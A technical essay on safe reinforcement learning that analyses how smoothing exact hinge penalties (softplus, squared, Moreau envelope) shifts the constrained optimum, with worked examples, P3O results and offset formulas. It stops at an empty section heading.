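# Smoothed safety penalties in policy optimization: how much constraint violation they permit and what they gain in gradient stability

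## What is an exact safety penalty, and why does it need a kink?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error a policy for choosing actions that earn a high total reward. Safe reinforcement learning also measures a cost and sets a limit on it. For example, a walking robot should cover ground quickly but rarely leave a marked strip. A common way to enforce the limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the cost exceeds it. The penalty is called exact if, once its coefficient passes some finite threshold, the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy that respects the limit. The simplest exact penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps. Several recent training methods smooth out the kink to make learning steadier, but the best policy under the smoothed penalty then usually either violates the limit or is more cautious than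 it needs to be.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

A Markov decision process describes the agent's task. At each step t, the agent observes a state s_t, picks an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is the expected discounted return J_R(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t], where the discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

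A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c_t at every step and a limit d. The aim is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected discounted cost J_C(π) is at most d (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026, *CSPO*). The limit applies to an average over trajectories, so single runs can exceed it even when the policy satisfies the constraint. If f = −J_R is the negative return and g = J_C − d is the constraint value, the task takes the standard form of minimizing f subject to g ≤ 0.

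In practice the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and the agent improves it by gradient steps. The environment's transition probabilities are unknown, so nobody can differentiate through them. The policy gradient theorem gets around this. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, write it, up to a constant factor, as

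∇J_R(θ) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_t Σ_{k≤t} ∇ log π_θ(a_k | s_k) ].

Each positive reward pushes up the probabilities of the actions before it, in proportion to the reward's size. The agent can compute everything inside the expectation, so averaging over sampled trajectories estimates the gradient. Replacing the rewards with costs gives an estimate of the gradient of g from the same trajectories.

The right weight for the cost gradient relative to the reward gradient is the multiplier λ*. If the designer loosens the limit from d to d + u, λ* is the rate at which the best attainable return rises at u = 0, measured in reward per unit of extra cost. The Lagrangian f + λg adds λ for each unit of cost over the limit and subtracts λ for each unit under it. In a well-behaved problem, the constrained optimum minimizes f + λ*g, and either g = 0 there or λ* = 0, because slightly loosening a limit that already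 has slack doesn't raise the best attainable return.

Primal-dual methods try to learn the multiplier λ during training by raising it while g is positive and lowering it while g is negative. Belouadah and colleagues describe the usual complaint that λ lags behind the policy. It is too small when a violation begins and too large after the violation has ended, so training oscillates.

Even the optimal multiplier λ* may not be enough to identify an optimal policy. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains that the set of constrained optima differs from the set of policies that are best under the Lagrangian at λ*. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that the optimal multiplier "may be uninformative about the optimal policy". For example, if we minimize −2x subject to x ≤ 1, the optimal multiplier is 2.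 The Lagrangian −2x + 2(x − 1) then equals −2 for every x, so it has the same value at the optimum x = 1 as at the infeasible point x = 50.

### The hinge penalty

The hinge penalty charges for violation and gives no credit for staying under the limit. The penalized problem is to minimize

f + κ max(0, g),

where the penalty coefficient κ is the slope above the limit. Machine-learning papers call it the ReLU penalty, and optimization papers the l1 penalty. Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, traces exact penalties of this kind to Eremin and Zangwill, who introduced them in the 1960s.

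For convex problems the exactness proof takes a few lines. Let f and g be convex, and let some point satisfy g < 0 (Slater's condition). Convex duality then supplies a multiplier λ* ≥ 0 such that the constrained optimum x* minimizes f + λ*g, with λ*g(x*) = 0. Take any κ > λ*. For every x,

f(x) + κ max(0, g(x)) ≥ f(x) + λ* max(0, g(x)) ≥ f(x) + λ* g(x) ≥ f(x*).

The first inequality holds because κ exceeds λ*, the second because max(0, g) is never smaller than g, and the third because x* minimizes the Lagrangian. The penalty at x* is zero, so f(x*) is also its penalized value, and x* minimizes the penalized objective. Where g(x) > 0 the first inequality is strict, so no violating point can tie with x*. The penalty is zero at every other point, so the minimizers of the penalized objective are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. Mangasarian's *Sufficiency of Exact Penalty Minimization*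 proves a version for convex programs that uses a single value of the coefficient and does not assume that the constrained problem has a solution. Nonconvex objectives need further conditions, because the third inequality relies on convexity.

A one-dimensional example is to minimize ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1. The unconstrained minimum is at x = 3, so the constraint g = x − 1 ≤ 0 moves the optimum to x = 1. The Lagrangian ½(x − 3)² + λ(x − 1) has its minimum at x = 3 − λ, which equals 1 when λ = 2, so λ* = 2. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best objective value falls as the limit is relaxed. With the limit at 1 + u, the best value is ½(2 − u)², which falls at rate 2 when u = 0.

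With the hinge added and κ = 3, the slope of the penalized objective is (x − 3) + 3 = x above the limit, which is positive, and x − 3 below it, which is negative. The minimum is therefore exactly at x = 1. With κ = 1, the slope above the limit is x − 2, so the minimum moves to x = 2, where the penalized objective is 1.5, compared with 2 at the limit. The offset, meaning the value of g at the penalized optimum, is then 1, which violates the constraint.

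### Why a smooth penalty cannot do the same

The penalty is exact because, at the limit, the hinge has every slope from 0 to κ at once. In the example, the objective pulls x outward with force 2, and the kink can push back with any force up to κ. One value of κ therefore works for every problem whose multiplier λ* is smaller than κ, so nobody has to know λ* precisely.

*A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) gives a short argument that smooth penalties lack this ability. If a penalty is zero within the limit and positive outside it, the constrained optimum x* minimizes the penalty, so a smooth penalty has zero derivative there. If x* also minimizes the objective plus κ times the penalty, the objective's derivative must be zero there too, whatever κ is. That happens only when the limit was not restricting the optimum. In the example, the objective's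 slope at x = 1 is −2, so no smooth penalty of this kind can keep the minimum there. The argument does not cover a smooth penalty that already rises below the limit, but such a penalty has only one slope at g = 0, and that slope would have to match λ* exactly.

The squared penalty κ max(0, g)² is the standard smooth alternative. In the example, its optimum has an offset of 2/(1 + 2κ), which shrinks as κ grows but never reaches zero.

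| Penalty coefficient κ | Offset with the hinge | Offset with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.010 |

At κ = 1 the squared penalty does better because the hinge is still below its threshold. Past the threshold, the hinge leaves no violation, while the squared penalty needs κ = 100 to reduce the violation to a hundredth. Abbasov notes that as the coefficient of a smooth penalty grows, the penalized problem becomes increasingly ill-conditioned. Wolf and colleagues still choose the squared penalty for their main algorithm because their convergence proof relies on smoothness and they only require the violation to be below a chosen tolerance.

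Dolgopolik also gives a test that doesn't require convexity. It uses the ratio of the drop in the objective to the rise in the penalty term (without its coefficient) for a small step from the optimum to outside the limit. If this ratio stays bounded as the step shrinks, the penalty is exact near that optimum, and the limiting value of the ratio, if positive, is the threshold for κ. In the example, a step of e lowers the objective by 2e − e²/2. The hinge term rises by e, so the ratio tends to 2, which is λ*. The squared term rises by e², so the ratio goes to infinity.

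### Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the hinge penalty to policy optimization. Its method, P3O, extends Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used 2017 algorithm that collects data with the current policy π_k and then takes several gradient steps on that data.

PPO works with two quantities. The advantage A_R(s, a) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state, and the ratio r(θ) compares the new policy's probability of the action with the old one's. Their product estimates the improvement. PPO also computes the product with the ratio clipped to the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and keeps whichever of the two is less favorable, so the update gains nothing by moving a probability further. P3O does the same for cost, with a cost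 advantage A_C. For a single constraint its loss is

L(θ) = L_R(θ) + κ max(0, L_C(θ)), where

L_R(θ) = E[ −min( r A_R, clip(r) A_R ) ] and

L_C(θ) = E[ max( r A_C, clip(r) A_C ) ] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

The last term is the current policy's constraint value, scaled by 1 − γ. The expectation before it estimates how the update will change that value, so L_C is a cautious estimate of g for the new policy, up to scale. The hinge applies to this average, not to each sample. The loss has one hinge term per constraint.

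Zhang and colleagues state in their Theorem 1 that the penalized and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. The theorem concerns the problem before clipping, with states drawn from the new policy. Its proof is essentially the chain of inequalities above, and two of its steps need repair or support.

The more serious problem is with the third inequality. Zhang and colleagues argue that the constrained optimum minimizes the Lagrangian because it satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions, but in a nonconvex problem those conditions do not guarantee a minimum. For example, if we minimize −x² for x between 0 and 10, subject to x ≤ 1, the optimum is x = 1 and the first-order multiplier is 2. With κ = 3, the penalized objective is −1 at x = 1 and −73 at x = 10, so the penalized optimum is x = 10, which violates the constraint.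 κ has to exceed 11 for the penalized optimum to be x = 1.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the third inequality holds for CMDPs if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each pair of state and action. The set of these measures is convex, and both return and cost are linear in them. Mixing the measures of two policies therefore gives the measure of a third, whose return and cost are the corresponding mixtures. This makes the best attainable return a concave function of the cost limit. A concave curve lies below its tangent, which is the third inequality when the tangent's slope is λ*. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the duality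 gap is small if the network can approximate every policy closely. The assumption in the P3O proof therefore holds for the full set of policies and nearly holds for a rich network. However, it describes the global optimum, which gradient descent may not find.

The other step is the case κ = λ*. In the linear example, −2x + 2 max(0, x − 1) equals −2 for every x ≥ 1, so violating points tie with the optimum and the two solution sets differ. The theorem therefore needs κ strictly above the multiplier, and *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) states its version with a strict inequality. Such ties are plausible in a CMDP because, with finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure. The best return is then a piecewise linear function of the constraint limit, and the example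 applies along each linear piece.

The exact problem uses states from the new policy, but the states in a batch come from the old policy π_k. Theorem 2 of the P3O paper bounds the resulting error in the objective by a quantity of order κm√δ, where m is the number of constraints and δ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far the update has moved the policy. Theorem 1 requires κ to exceed an unknown multiplier, but raising κ loosens the error bound. Halving the bound at a fixed κ requires δ to be a quarter as large. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ step by step up to a cap or normalizing the advantages so that one fixed value works for many tasks. They used κ = 20 in their experiments.

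They compared P3O with three other methods, using five random seeds and 10 million interactions per run. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) solves a quadratic approximation of the constrained problem at each step, PPO-Lagrangian learns λ during training, and FOCOPS first solves for the best policy and then fits the network to it. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running along a wide circle and incurs cost outside a narrow strip. In PointGather, a point-shaped agent collects apples and should avoid bombs. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals.

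| Task and measure | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle reward | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 232.08 ± 19.87 |
| AntCircle cost (limit 50) | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 34.50 ± 11.21 |
| PointGather reward | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 3.14 ± 0.79 |
| PointGather cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

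P3O has the highest mean reward on both tasks, and its cost ends near the limit, 8% below it on AntCircle and 2% above it on PointGather. An exact penalty should produce this result, but it is weak evidence for exactness. Both intervals contain the limit and extend 15 to 20% on either side, so an offset of several percent in either direction would look the same. The hinge has also been useful outside PPO. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses it, with a coefficient of 5, in an algorithm for simulated driving that learns from stored experience.

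### Why practitioners object to the kink

The hinge causes trouble near the limit mainly because its slope jumps there. In the worked example with κ = 3, the slope of the penalized objective is −2.01 at x = 0.99 and +1.01 at x = 1.01. An agent near the limit has only a noisy estimate of g, so chance determines whether the cost gradient enters with weight κ or not at all, and gradient steps can oscillate across the limit. Gao and colleagues object that the hinge is not differentiable at the limit and so yields "inaccurate gradient information" where the best policy often lies. The missing derivative is itself a small problem, because the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a training run will hardly ever land exactly on g = 0.

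Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the slightly different objection that a penalty that starts only at the violation gives the agent no reason to slow down beforehand, and that learning changes abruptly once the penalty switches on. This objection is fair for the hinge. They also apply it to the logarithmic barrier, but it is wrong there because a barrier acts below the limit.

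The usual remedy is to make the slope rise gradually instead of jumping, which generally moves the optimum off the limit. The softplus, κμ log(1 + exp(g/μ)), lies above the hinge everywhere and approaches it as the smoothing width μ shrinks. The log barrier, −(1/t) log(−g), is defined only below the limit and grows without bound as g approaches zero. A larger t makes it weaker at any fixed distance from the limit. The Moreau envelope, the minimum over z of κ max(0, z) + (g − z)²/(2μ), never rises above the hinge and replaces the kink with a short parabolic segment that begins at the limit.

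## Where does the optimum move when the penalty is smoothed?

The optimum moves to the point where the slope of the penalty equals the multiplier. This condition applies to the softplus, the log barrier, the Moreau envelope and the hinge itself, and determines the direction and size of the offset.

### One condition for every penalty

Let v(u) be the lowest value of f among all points with g ≤ u. Burke (1991) calls v the value function in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*. In a CMDP, −v(u) is the best return attainable when the cost limit is d + u. Raising u can only add allowed policies, so v never increases with u. The rate at which v falls, λ(u) = −v′(u), is the multiplier for the limit d + u, and λ(0) = λ*.

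Let φ be any penalty that never decreases as g grows. The penalized problem, which may involve millions of network parameters, then reduces to a problem in the single number u:

min over x of f(x) + φ(g(x)) = min over u of v(u) + φ(u).

To see that the right side is no larger than the left, take any x and set u = g(x). This x is one of the points with g ≤ u, so v(u) ≤ f(x). For the reverse, take any u and a point x with f(x) = v(u) and g(x) ≤ u. Since φ never decreases, φ(g(x)) ≤ φ(u), so the left side is no larger than the right. The first step also shows that if x minimizes the penalized objective, then u = g(x) minimizes v + φ. The offset is therefore a minimizer of v + φ, and where both functions are differentiable it satisfies

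φ′(u) = λ(u).

In the earlier example of minimizing ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, loosening the limit by u gives a minimum of v(u) = ½(2 − u)², which falls at rate λ(u) = 2 − u, for u up to 2. The squared penalty κ max(0, g)² has slope 2κu above the limit, which equals λ(u) at the offset found earlier, u = 2/(1 + 2κ). The slope of the hinge jumps from 0 to κ at u = 0, so the optimum stays on the limit whenever κ is at least λ* = 2.

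If v and φ are both convex, λ(u) never rises with u and φ′(u) never falls, so the direction of the offset depends only on how they compare at u = 0. The optimum violates the constraint if φ′(0) is below λ*, because v + φ is still falling at u = 0, and leaves a margin if φ′(0) is above λ*.

For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, v is convex and piecewise linear, so λ(u) is a decreasing step function. At each corner of v, the multiplier drops to a lower value, and the optimum stays at the corner for every penalty slope between the two values. A smooth penalty can therefore be exact over a range of coefficients if the limit d falls on a corner. A designer who sets d for safety reasons has no reason to expect this, so the rest of this section assumes v is differentiable at d.

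### Why a smooth penalty misses the limit

If the constraint binds, so that λ* > 0, and φ is differentiable everywhere and constant below the limit, then every optimum violates the constraint, whatever the coefficient and whether or not the problem is convex. By Dolgopolik's argument, φ′(0) = 0 and the optimum cannot stay on the limit. A small violation u lowers the value function v by about λ*u and raises φ by an amount that shrinks faster than u, so a small enough violation lowers v + φ. Moving below the limit cannot lower v + φ, because v is at least v(0) there and φ is unchanged.

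Censor and Zenios (1997), in *Parallel Optimization*, prove that as the penalty coefficient grows, the penalty term measured without its coefficient never increases from one solution to the next. They also prove that the objective value approaches the constrained optimum from below, where values are better than any feasible solution can achieve.

The condition also gives a minimum size for the offset. Let the slope of φ rise by at most L per unit of g, and let λ(u) fall by at most M per unit of u. Then φ′(u) ≤ Lu and λ(u) ≥ λ* − Mu, so the two can meet only at

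u ≥ λ*/(L + M).

In the example, the squared penalty has L = 2κ and M = 1, and the bound holds with equality. The bound applies to any penalty that is flat below the limit, so such a penalty can have a small offset only if its curvature L is large.

A penalty that starts rising below the limit has φ′(0) > 0 and can reduce the violation. If φ′(0) is below λ*, then λ* − φ′(0) replaces λ* in the bound. The optimum is exactly at the limit only if φ′(0) equals λ*, but nobody knows λ* in advance because it depends on the reward scale, the environment and the limit. *A new exact penalty function* (2002) avoids this difficulty by adding a variable to the optimization problem that controls both the weight of the penalty and the amount of smoothing.

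### A small gap in value does not mean a small offset

A smoothed penalty can be close to the hinge in value while its optimum is far from the limit. According to *On the Smoothing of the Square-Root Exact Penalty Function*, Chen and Mangasarian obtained the softplus by integrating the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difference between the softplus κμ log(1 + exp(g/μ)) and the hinge is

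κμ log(1 + exp(−|g|/μ)).

The difference between the softplus and hinge penalties is largest at the constraint limit, where it equals κμ log 2. Replacing the hinge with the softplus therefore raises the minimum value of the penalized objective by at most this amount. This increase is the value gap, which does not measure how far the optimum moves.

The value gap can be a completely misleading measure of the violation. In the quadratic example with κ = 4 and μ = 0.1, the softplus has slope 2 at the limit, which equals λ*, so the optimum is exactly on the limit. Yet the value gap is 0.277, the largest it can be. In the linear example, −2x subject to x ≤ 1, with κ = 2, the penalized objective above the limit equals −2 + 2μ log(1 + exp(−u/μ)), which falls toward −2 as u grows but never reaches it. The value gap therefore shrinks to zero while the violation grows without bound.

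A bound on the value gap does still limit the violation if κ exceeds λ*. Let x̂ minimize the softplus objective, and let w = max(0, g(x̂)) be its violation. Then

f(x̂) + κw ≤ f(x̂) + φ(g(x̂)) ≤ f(x*) + φ(g(x*)) ≤ f(x*) + κμ log 2.

The first inequality holds because the softplus lies above the hinge, the second because x̂ is the minimizer, and the third because g(x*) ≤ 0. For a convex problem, duality also gives f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) − λ*w. Combining the two,

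w ≤ κμ log 2 / (κ − λ*).

For a smoothing that lies at most a below the hinge and at most b above it, a + b replaces κμ log 2.

Each extra unit of violation adds κ to the hinge penalty and improves the objective by at most λ*, so the penalized objective rises by at least κ − λ*, the denominator of the bound. Smoothing can reduce the extra penalty for violating the limit, compared with staying on it, by at most κμ log 2 in total. As κ approaches λ*, the denominator goes to zero, and that reduction could offset the rise from a violation of any size. The linear example shows that this can happen. Raising κ lowers the bound, but only towards μ log 2, not zero.

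The table compares the bound with the actual offset in the quadratic example, where λ* = 2 and μ = 0.1.

| Penalty coefficient κ | Actual offset | Bound on the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | none |
| 2.1 | 0.185 | 1.456 |
| 2.5 | 0.113 | 0.347 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.139 |
| 10 | −0.131 | 0.087 |

Near κ = 2 the bound is far too pessimistic because it does not account for the fall in λ(u) as the limit loosens. At κ = 10 it permits a violation of 0.087, while the real optimum satisfies the constraint with a margin of 0.131. A bound on the value gap limits only violation, so it does not capture the loss from that margin.

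### The classical bounds

Censor and Zenios present an analysis by Pinar and Zenios of a penalty that is quadratic just above the limit and linear for larger violations. It equals zero for g ≤ 0, κg²/(2ε) for g between 0 and ε, and κ(g − ε/2) for larger g. This is the Moreau envelope of the hinge with ε = κμ. The analysis assumes that the objective and constraints are convex and continuously differentiable, that the solution set is nonempty and bounded, and that some point satisfies every constraint strictly. Each of the m penalized constraints has its own penalty term.

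The smoothed penalty lies below the sum of hinges by at most mκε/2. If κ exceeds every multiplier, the minimum of the smoothed objective is therefore at most mκε/2 below the constrained optimum. Both of these are value gaps. For feasibility, Censor and Zenios call a point ε-feasible if it violates no constraint by more than ε. They prove that the smoothed optimum is ε-feasible once

κ ≥ (1 + √m) μ*,

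where μ* is any number larger than every multiplier. (Their formula is undefined for m = 1, but its limit is 2μ*.) The objective f at such a point is at most mκε better than at the constrained optimum.

The threshold does not depend on ε, so a designer can fix κ and shrink the violation by reducing ε alone. If the current solution is ε-feasible, their algorithm keeps κ and lowers ε; otherwise it raises κ. It stops at a chosen tolerance, because driving ε to zero would bring back the kink. It guarantees only an ε-feasible point, and by the argument above a binding constraint always leaves some violation.

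For one constraint, the condition φ′(u) = λ(u) gives a sharper result. If the violation exceeded ε, the penalty's slope would be κ, but λ(u) is at most λ* whenever the constraint is violated. So κ > λ*, half the classical threshold, is enough for ε-feasibility. The factor of two arises because the classical argument compares values instead of slopes. With a value gap of κε/2, the general bound on the violation is κε/(2(κ − λ*)), which is at most ε only when κ ≥ 2λ*.

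In the quadratic example with κ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the condition is 40u = 2 − u, so the offset is 0.049. The objective is 0.096 better than at the constrained optimum, compared with a classical bound of 0.4. This improvement comes entirely from violating the constraint and is about λ* per unit of violation. In a CMDP it appears as extra reward, so a smoothed method can outscore an exact one simply by violating the limit.

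Censor and Zenios also use the slope of the penalty at the smoothed optimum to estimate the multiplier. This applies the same condition, but uses the violation to find the multiplier. In the example, the slope is 40 × 0.049 ≈ 1.95, which is close to λ* = 2 and is exactly the multiplier for a limit loosened by 0.049.

### When the value function is not convex

The reduction to v + φ does not require convexity, so the condition φ′(u) = λ(u) still holds at any optimum where both functions are differentiable. Without convexity, though, the condition may have several solutions, and some of them can be maxima or merely local minima. Where v is concave, λ(u) rises with u, so each additional unit of violation improves the objective more than the last. A small change in the smoothing can then move the global optimum a long way.

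The earlier nonconvex example shows such a jump. The task is to minimize −x² for x between 0 and 10, subject to x ≤ 1, and the hinge is exact once κ exceeds 11. With κ = 11.1, the quadratic-then-linear penalty and ε = 0.1, the optimum is near the limit, at an offset of 0.018. The penalized objective is −1.018 there and −0.655 at x = 10. At ε = 0.2, the best point near the limit reaches −1.037, but x = 10 reaches −1.21, so the optimum moves there and the offset jumps to 9. This happens because smoothing lowers the penalty at x = 10 by κε/2, which is now more than the small advantage x = 1 had over x = 10 under the hinge. In nonconvex problems, then, the value gap does affect the position of the optimum, because it can change which of two distant minima is lower.

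Even the hinge may have no exact coefficient if v falls infinitely fast at the limit. For example, minimizing −x subject to x² ≤ 0 gives v(u) = −√u, which is infinitely steep at zero. The optimum with the hinge is x = 1/(2κ), so the offset is 1/(4κ²), which is positive for every κ. This problem is convex, but no point satisfies its constraint strictly. Burke proves that a finite exact coefficient exists at a solution exactly when the problem is "calm" there, meaning that a small violation of the constraint improves the objective by at most a fixed multiple of the violation. Like Dolgopolik's ratio test, this result is local, so there may still be a better minimum far outside the limit.

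Shrinking the smoothing width during the search is one way to deal with several minima. In *Constrained Global Optimization by Smoothing*, Norkin, Pichler and Kozyriev (2023) add an exact penalty to the objective, then average the sum over random displacements of x. They start with wide averaging, which removes shallow local minima but changes deep ones little, and gradually narrow it, starting each search from the previous result. Because this also smooths the objective, φ′(u) = λ(u) doesn't give the offset at a fixed width. Their convergence theory relies on epi-convergence, a form of convergence in which limits of minimizers are minimizers of the limit function. Burke and Hoheisel (2013) also build a general framework for smoothing on epi-convergence in *Epi-Convergent Smoothing with Applications to Convex Composite Functions*. Epi-convergence guarantees that the offset vanishes in the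 limit, but it doesn't give the offset at the width where training stops.

For CMDPs, Paternain and colleagues' result implies that v is convex over the full set of policies, so jumps of this kind can arise only when the network cannot represent some of those policies.

### Several constraints

With m constraints, v depends on m numbers u_1, …, u_m, and each constraint has its own condition: φ_i′(u_i) = λ_i(u_1, …, u_m). The equations are coupled because each multiplier depends on all the limits. For example, a delivery robot may have one limit on energy use and another on collisions. If extra energy lets it drive faster, exceeding the energy limit can increase the reward gained by tolerating collisions, so the collision offset grows too.

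In a convex problem, the offsets of the smoothed optimum still satisfy one joint inequality,

Σ φ_i′(u_i) u_i ≤ Σ λ_i* u_i.

The inequality follows from adding two others, which hold because the smoothed optimum minimizes the Lagrangian whose multipliers are the penalty slopes and the constrained optimum minimizes the one with multipliers λ_i*. It also halves the classical threshold on κ for m constraints. Let λ_max be the largest multiplier. If one violation exceeded ε, its term would make the left side larger than the right by more than (κ − λ_max)ε. Each of the other m − 1 constraints can offset at most λ_max² ε/(4κ) of that difference. Together they cannot offset all of it once κ > λ_max(1 + √m)/2, so no violation can exceed ε. With four constraints, κ must exceed 1.5 times the largest multiplier, compared with 3 times under the classical condition.

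How large κ has to be also depends on how the penalty combines the constraints. With a separate hinge for each constraint, as in P3O, κ has to exceed only the largest multiplier. Abbasov's penalty applies only to the largest single violation, so a policy that violates every limit by the same amount is penalized no more than one that violates a single limit by that amount. In general, κ then has to exceed the sum of the multipliers.

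Constraints that do not bind can also shift the optimum. Such a constraint has λ_i* = 0, and a penalty that is flat below the limit adds no gradient for it. The softplus and the log barrier have a positive slope there, so they keep pushing the policy away from a limit it already satisfies. With many constraints these pushes add up, and the policy loses reward even if no limit is close to binding.

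## How much violation does a softplus penalty permit?

A softplus penalty permits a violation only if its coefficient κ is less than twice the multiplier. At twice the multiplier, the optimum lies on the limit, and a larger coefficient moves it further inside the limit than the constraint requires. Two policy optimization methods, EPO and P2BPO, replace P3O's exact hinge with a softplus, but neither paper works out where this moves the optimum.

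### The offset and its sign

The softplus penalty φ(g) = κμ log(1 + exp(g/μ)) has the slope

φ′(g) = κ / (1 + exp(−g/μ)).

The penalty's slope is κ times the logistic function of g/μ. It is close to zero far below the limit, κ/2 at the limit and close to κ far above it. The curvature is greatest at the limit, where it equals L = κ/(4μ).

Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2022), in *New Penalized Stochastic Gradient Methods for Linearly Constrained Strongly Convex Optimization*, proposed the softplus as a penalty for problems with very many constraints. Their derivation explains why the slope at the limit is half of κ. The hinge max(0, g) is the largest value of rg over all weights r between 0 and 1. The softplus is the result of the same maximization after adding μ times the entropy of r, −r log r − (1 − r) log(1 − r), which is largest at r = ½. At the limit, g = 0, so rg is zero for every r and the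 maximum is at r = ½. The product κr estimates the multiplier, so the estimate at the limit is κ/2 in every problem.

At the optimum the penalty's slope equals the multiplier λ, so exp(−u/μ) = (κ − λ)/λ, and the offset is

u = μ log(λ/(κ − λ)).

The logarithm is positive when κ is between λ and 2λ, zero when κ = 2λ and negative when κ is larger. Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25, each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward (so λ = 2), and μ = 1. The robot's expected cost settles at 25.7 with κ = 3, at 25 with κ = 4, and at 22.8 with κ = 20. With κ = 2 or less, the formula has no solution because the penalty's slope never reaches λ. The cost then keeps rising unless λ falls below κ.

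Strictly, the λ in the formula is λ(u), the multiplier at the shifted limit. In a convex problem, λ(u) is at most λ* when the optimum violates the limit and at least λ* when it leaves a margin. Using λ* in the formula therefore gives the offset the right sign and never understates its size. For a single constraint, this bound is much tighter than the one from the value gap. At κ = 3, μ = 0.075 and λ* = 2, the two bounds on the violation are 0.052 and 0.156. The tighter bound is exact wherever the best return is a linear function of the limit, as it is between the corners of a finite CMDP.

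Li, Grigas and Atamtürk (2023), in *On the Softplus Penalty for Constrained Convex Optimization*, give an example that confirms the formula. They minimize a sum of variables, each constrained to be at least zero. Every multiplier is 1, and for κ between 1 and 2 each variable ends at μ log(κ − 1), which is negative. Each constraint is therefore violated by μ log(1/(κ − 1)), which is the formula with λ = 1.

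For strongly convex objectives, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, their main theorem bounds the offset in either direction by a multiple of μ log(C/μ), where C depends on the problem. The logarithm is necessary because the theorem includes the threshold case κ = λ*. In their second example, which adds ½x² for each variable, the violation at the threshold is 3.4μ when μ = 0.01 and 5.2μ when μ = 0.001. It vanishes as μ shrinks, but more slowly than μ does. Once κ is clearly above λ*, the offset is proportional to μ. For the quadratic example with κ = 3 and μ = 0.075, the theorem's bound is 0.329, about seven times the actual offset.

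### The penalty below the limit

A policy that satisfies the constraint still incurs a softplus penalty. The penalty's slope is 27% of κ at one smoothing width below the limit, 5% at three widths, and 0.7% at five. This residual slope reduces the violation when κ is small and creates a margin inside the limit when κ is large. With κ = 20 and λ = 2, the slope at the limit is 10, five times what is needed to hold the policy there. The policy therefore settles 2.2 widths inside the limit, where the slope is 2.

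Comparing coefficients at the same width is slightly unfair, because a larger κ also makes the penalty more sharply curved. If the training algorithm works only with curvature up to L, the smallest usable width is μ = κ/(4L). The table uses this width for the earlier problem of minimizing ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, with L = 10. The multiplier is λ(u) = 2 − u, so the offset u solves u = μ log((2 − u)/(κ − 2 + u)).

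| Coefficient κ | Width μ | Offset | Offset from the formula with λ* = 2 | Change in objective (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.055 | 0.101 | 0.127 | −0.197 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.047 | 0.052 | −0.092 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | −0.094 | −0.104 | +0.192 |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.302 | −0.347 | +0.649 |
| 20 | 0.5 | −0.889 | −1.099 | +2.174 |

At this curvature, a penalty that is flat below the limit permits a violation of at least 2/11, or about 0.18. The softplus with κ = 3 permits about a quarter of that, because its slope at the limit supplies 1.5 of the 2 units needed.

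The last row shows the risk of softening a working hinge penalty. κ = 20 is as good as κ = 3 with the hinge, but with a softplus of curvature 10 it more than doubles the objective, from 2 to 4.17.

A designer who knew λ* could set κ = 2λ* and remove the offset at any width. In practice, the designer has to guess λ*. If the true multiplier is 10% above the guess, the violation is about 0.2μ, which is harmless for a narrow softplus. If it is twice the guess, κ = λ* and the softplus may not hold the cost near the limit at all. Overestimating λ* is much safer: a guess ten times too high leaves a margin of at most 2.9μ below the limit, because the offset depends on κ only through a logarithm when μ is fixed. At a fixed curvature, however, μ grows with κ, and the margin grows slightly faster than κ.

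This explains why Li and colleagues found in their 2022 paper that coefficients much larger than the multiplier had little effect on their algorithm's performance, which seems to contradict the table. Their algorithm solves a sequence of penalized problems with smaller and smaller μ, so any margin shrinks toward zero. The margin remains when a reinforcement learning method trains with one fixed width.

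### Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization

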